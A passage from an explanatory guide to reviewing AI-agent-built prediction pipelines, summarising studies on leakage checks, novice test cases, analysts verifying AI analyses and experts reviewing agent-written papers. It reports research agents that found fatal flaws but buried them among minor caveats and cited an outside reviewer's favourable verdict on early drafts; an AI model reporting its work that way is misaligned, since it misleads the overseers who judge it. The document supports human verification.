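A reviewer can catch this error by shuffling the target column and rerunning the whole script from the raw table. Shuffling destroys any real relationship between the target and the other columns, so accuracy should fall to around 50%, but the faulty script will still report about 82%. The reviewer won't find the retention discount this way, because shuffling also breaks the link between the discount and leaving.

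Scaling the columns before the split is a similar mistake but usually a much smaller one, because scaling uses each column's mean and spread and ignores the target. With 200 rows, taking the mean of all of them instead of the 160 training rows typically moves the scaled values by about 0.035 standard deviations. A reviewer who rejects a pipeline for this reason alone may discard a good model, so it is better to correct the code and see whether the score changes.

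### Tests written by novices

People who can't read code need another way to check an agent's model. Starkova and Howley (2026), in *CoAutoML*, built one for Text-to-AutoML, an existing tool in which a language model writes and runs the pipeline. Text-to-AutoML requires a description of the inputs, output, objective, metric and files. When they asked 16 novices to write this description, nobody identified the right metric, and most of the data descriptions were too vague to use.

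In CoAutoML, the user uploads a table and an assistant proposes two or three assumptions about each column, which the user can correct. The user then enters at least two test cases. For example, a farmer predicting crop yields might enter urea fertiliser, a nitrogen level of 85 and an expected yield of 3.6.

The system uses these cases twice. Before training, a language model infers from them which column to predict, which inputs to use and how to score the result, and the user confirms or edits this plan. After training, a diagram shows the trained model's prediction, for example 3.58, next to the expected 3.6. The approach comes from a 2018 proposal by Yang and others, who had found that non-experts relied too heavily on accuracy as a measure of success.

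The same 16 people, 13 of whom had little or no coding experience, then tried CoAutoML. Each watched a five-minute video and thought aloud while working on one of four tasks, such as predicting house prices or students' grades. The study had no control group.

Fifteen people trained a model, and a system error stopped the other one. The median time from upload to first model was just under ten minutes. One of the 15 set up the task wrongly, predicting an exam score instead of a letter grade. Participants' median confidence that they could do machine-learning tasks with the tool on their own was 6 out of 7, but their median awareness of how the AI made its decisions was only 3.

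Starkova and Howley did not measure how much participants relied on wrong output. They did not deliberately include faulty models, and they asked participants about workload, control and confidence in using the tool, but not whether a particular model was fit to use. The models for identifying iris flowers were all 100% accurate, while the correctly configured models for letter grades averaged 39%. It is unclear whether participants would have treated the two groups of models differently.

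Almost no participants entered more than the minimum two test cases. If the cases are typical, a model that is right 39% of the time will get both right 15% of the time, so two cases will usually reveal its errors. But a model that is right 90% of the time will get at least one wrong in 19% of such tests, and a user might reject it for that. Three participants mistook the test cases for the training data, and one of them thought the model couldn't be trustworthy without many more cases.

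At the phone company, a test case would reveal that the discount field leaks only if the user left that field blank, as it would be on the day of the prediction. One participant wanted to create test cases by selecting rows from the dataset. This would save typing, but a copied row would include the discount and might already have been in the model's training data.

### How analysts check an AI's analysis

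In two older studies, people could read at least some of an AI's work. The tasks mostly involved filtering, grouping and summarising tables, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about predictive models.

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023), 22 professionals were asked to check answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter. They could see the AI's explanation, its code, and the data before and after each major step. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. In one, the question was how many items bought in November had been returned, and the AI counted units instead of distinct products.

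The participants made 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses. They noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52. At least four of those 34 analyses were correct, so at most 30 were faulty. The participants therefore noticed nothing wrong in at least nine of the 39 faulty analyses, or 23%. The true miss rate may be higher, because some of the problems they noticed may not have been the real error. The setting was also favourable, because a tutorial had just shown everyone that the AI could be wrong.

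In 41 of the 52 checks, people began with the AI's procedure rather than the data. One analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, found that the result matched, and approved a wrong answer. Others caught errors using outside knowledge, including one who noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Gu and colleagues also observed that people often found errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions about the data.

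*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents two alternatives to ordinary chat that let people edit such assumptions. In a preliminary study, the AI's average reply contained 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and people lost track of what it had assumed. The researchers then built one system that showed the assumptions and plan for the whole task before any code, and another that did the same for one small step at a time. When a user changed an assumption, the system rewrote the code that depended on it.

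They compared both designs with a chat version, using 18 experienced Python users and six tasks that the AI had failed in all ten trial runs on each system. The experimenter checked participants' answers and gave up to two hints, so those who completed a task may not have found its faults unaided. Starkova and Howley, who borrowed the editable assumptions for CoAutoML, say the study showed that such assumptions can improve the generated code. An AutoML agent could usefully display the assumption "the retention discount is known on the day of the prediction", which call-centre staff could correct without reading any code.

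### What expert reviewers caught

More capable agents make fewer programming mistakes, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the work answers the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question, which is close to AutoML, was how to detect when a prediction model for tabular data has become less accurate in use. The other was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights.

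An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model credits for each question. With almost no technical help, it reviewed the literature, repaired its computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the paper on detection 1 out of 6 and the paper on personality 2 out of 6, both clear rejections.

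The agent had also asked a second agent, which saw only the finished paper, for a review. This review contained many of the experts' main objections:

| Expert's objection | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|
| The failure of a few detection signals can't show that no such signal exists | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish this |
| The recommended detector repeats published work | The method is "off-the-shelf" |
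| Scoring traits by counting typical words may be circular, since the model trained on text full of them | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of the trait |
| The traits look hand-picked | They are the "friendliest possible case" |

So the agents had found the flaws but did not act on them properly. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the reviews listed the serious objections among many minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight, and added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed better data or a different approach. The experts knew which objections were fatal. The expert on detection also found that the main text and an appendix described different ways of triggering an alarm.

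Readers can miss a serious fault behind a long list of caveats as easily as behind a confident tone. Overconfident prose was not the main problem in these two papers. The expert on detection praised one for its honesty about its limitations, and the expert on personality called the other "dense and heavily hedged".

The agents never recommended acceptance in their reviews. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and the rejections are little evidence that AI reviewers are good at spotting bad work. One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

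The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers is also a very small sample. The researchers repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol and found many of the same weaknesses. However, this agent found a real dataset whose test cases differed from its training cases, while the first agent had mostly created such differences artificially. The researchers plan to test newer models, so these results may soon be out of date.

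The agents in this study handled the engineering well, and predicting cancellations is a much narrower task than writing an original paper, so the study is not a reason to distrust every agent-built pipeline. An AutoML team's experts should spend most of their time choosing suitable data and deciding what the evidence shows, because the agents had trouble with both.

### The order of the checks

The order below is inferred from these studies. Checks for the most basic faults come first, because finding one can make the later checks pointless. The reviewer reads the agent's summary late, as a mild form of cognitive forcing, so that it doesn't determine what they look at. Someone who can't read code can still hide rows, ask about dates and enter test cases, but needs a colleague for the rest.

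1. Before the agent starts, set aside test rows and write down the acceptance criteria, as for any AutoML run. Keep the rows where the agent can't reach them, and record the target and the day on which the company needs the prediction.
2. When the agent has finished, open the code and find where it builds the target. Count the rows before and after each filter or join, since a careless join can drop or duplicate customers.
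3. Find the line that splits the data, and make sure that every step that learns from the data comes after it. Then shuffle the target and rerun the script.
4. Ask when staff fill in the most important columns.
5. Run the finished pipeline on the hidden rows, together with the model the company uses now. Use the actual current model, because an agent's imitation of it may be worse and make the new one look better.
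6. Enter a few customers by hand, using only what the company would know on the day of the prediction. Include some unusual ones.
7. Read the agent's summary and compare its claims with the code. Ask for the scores of all the versions it tried.
8. Ask a second agent to list possible faults, and have someone who knows the business decide which ones matter. Repair those and repeat the affected checks. If no disqualifying fault remains and the score on the hidden rows is high enough, accept the model, even if the code looks nothing like what the team would have written.
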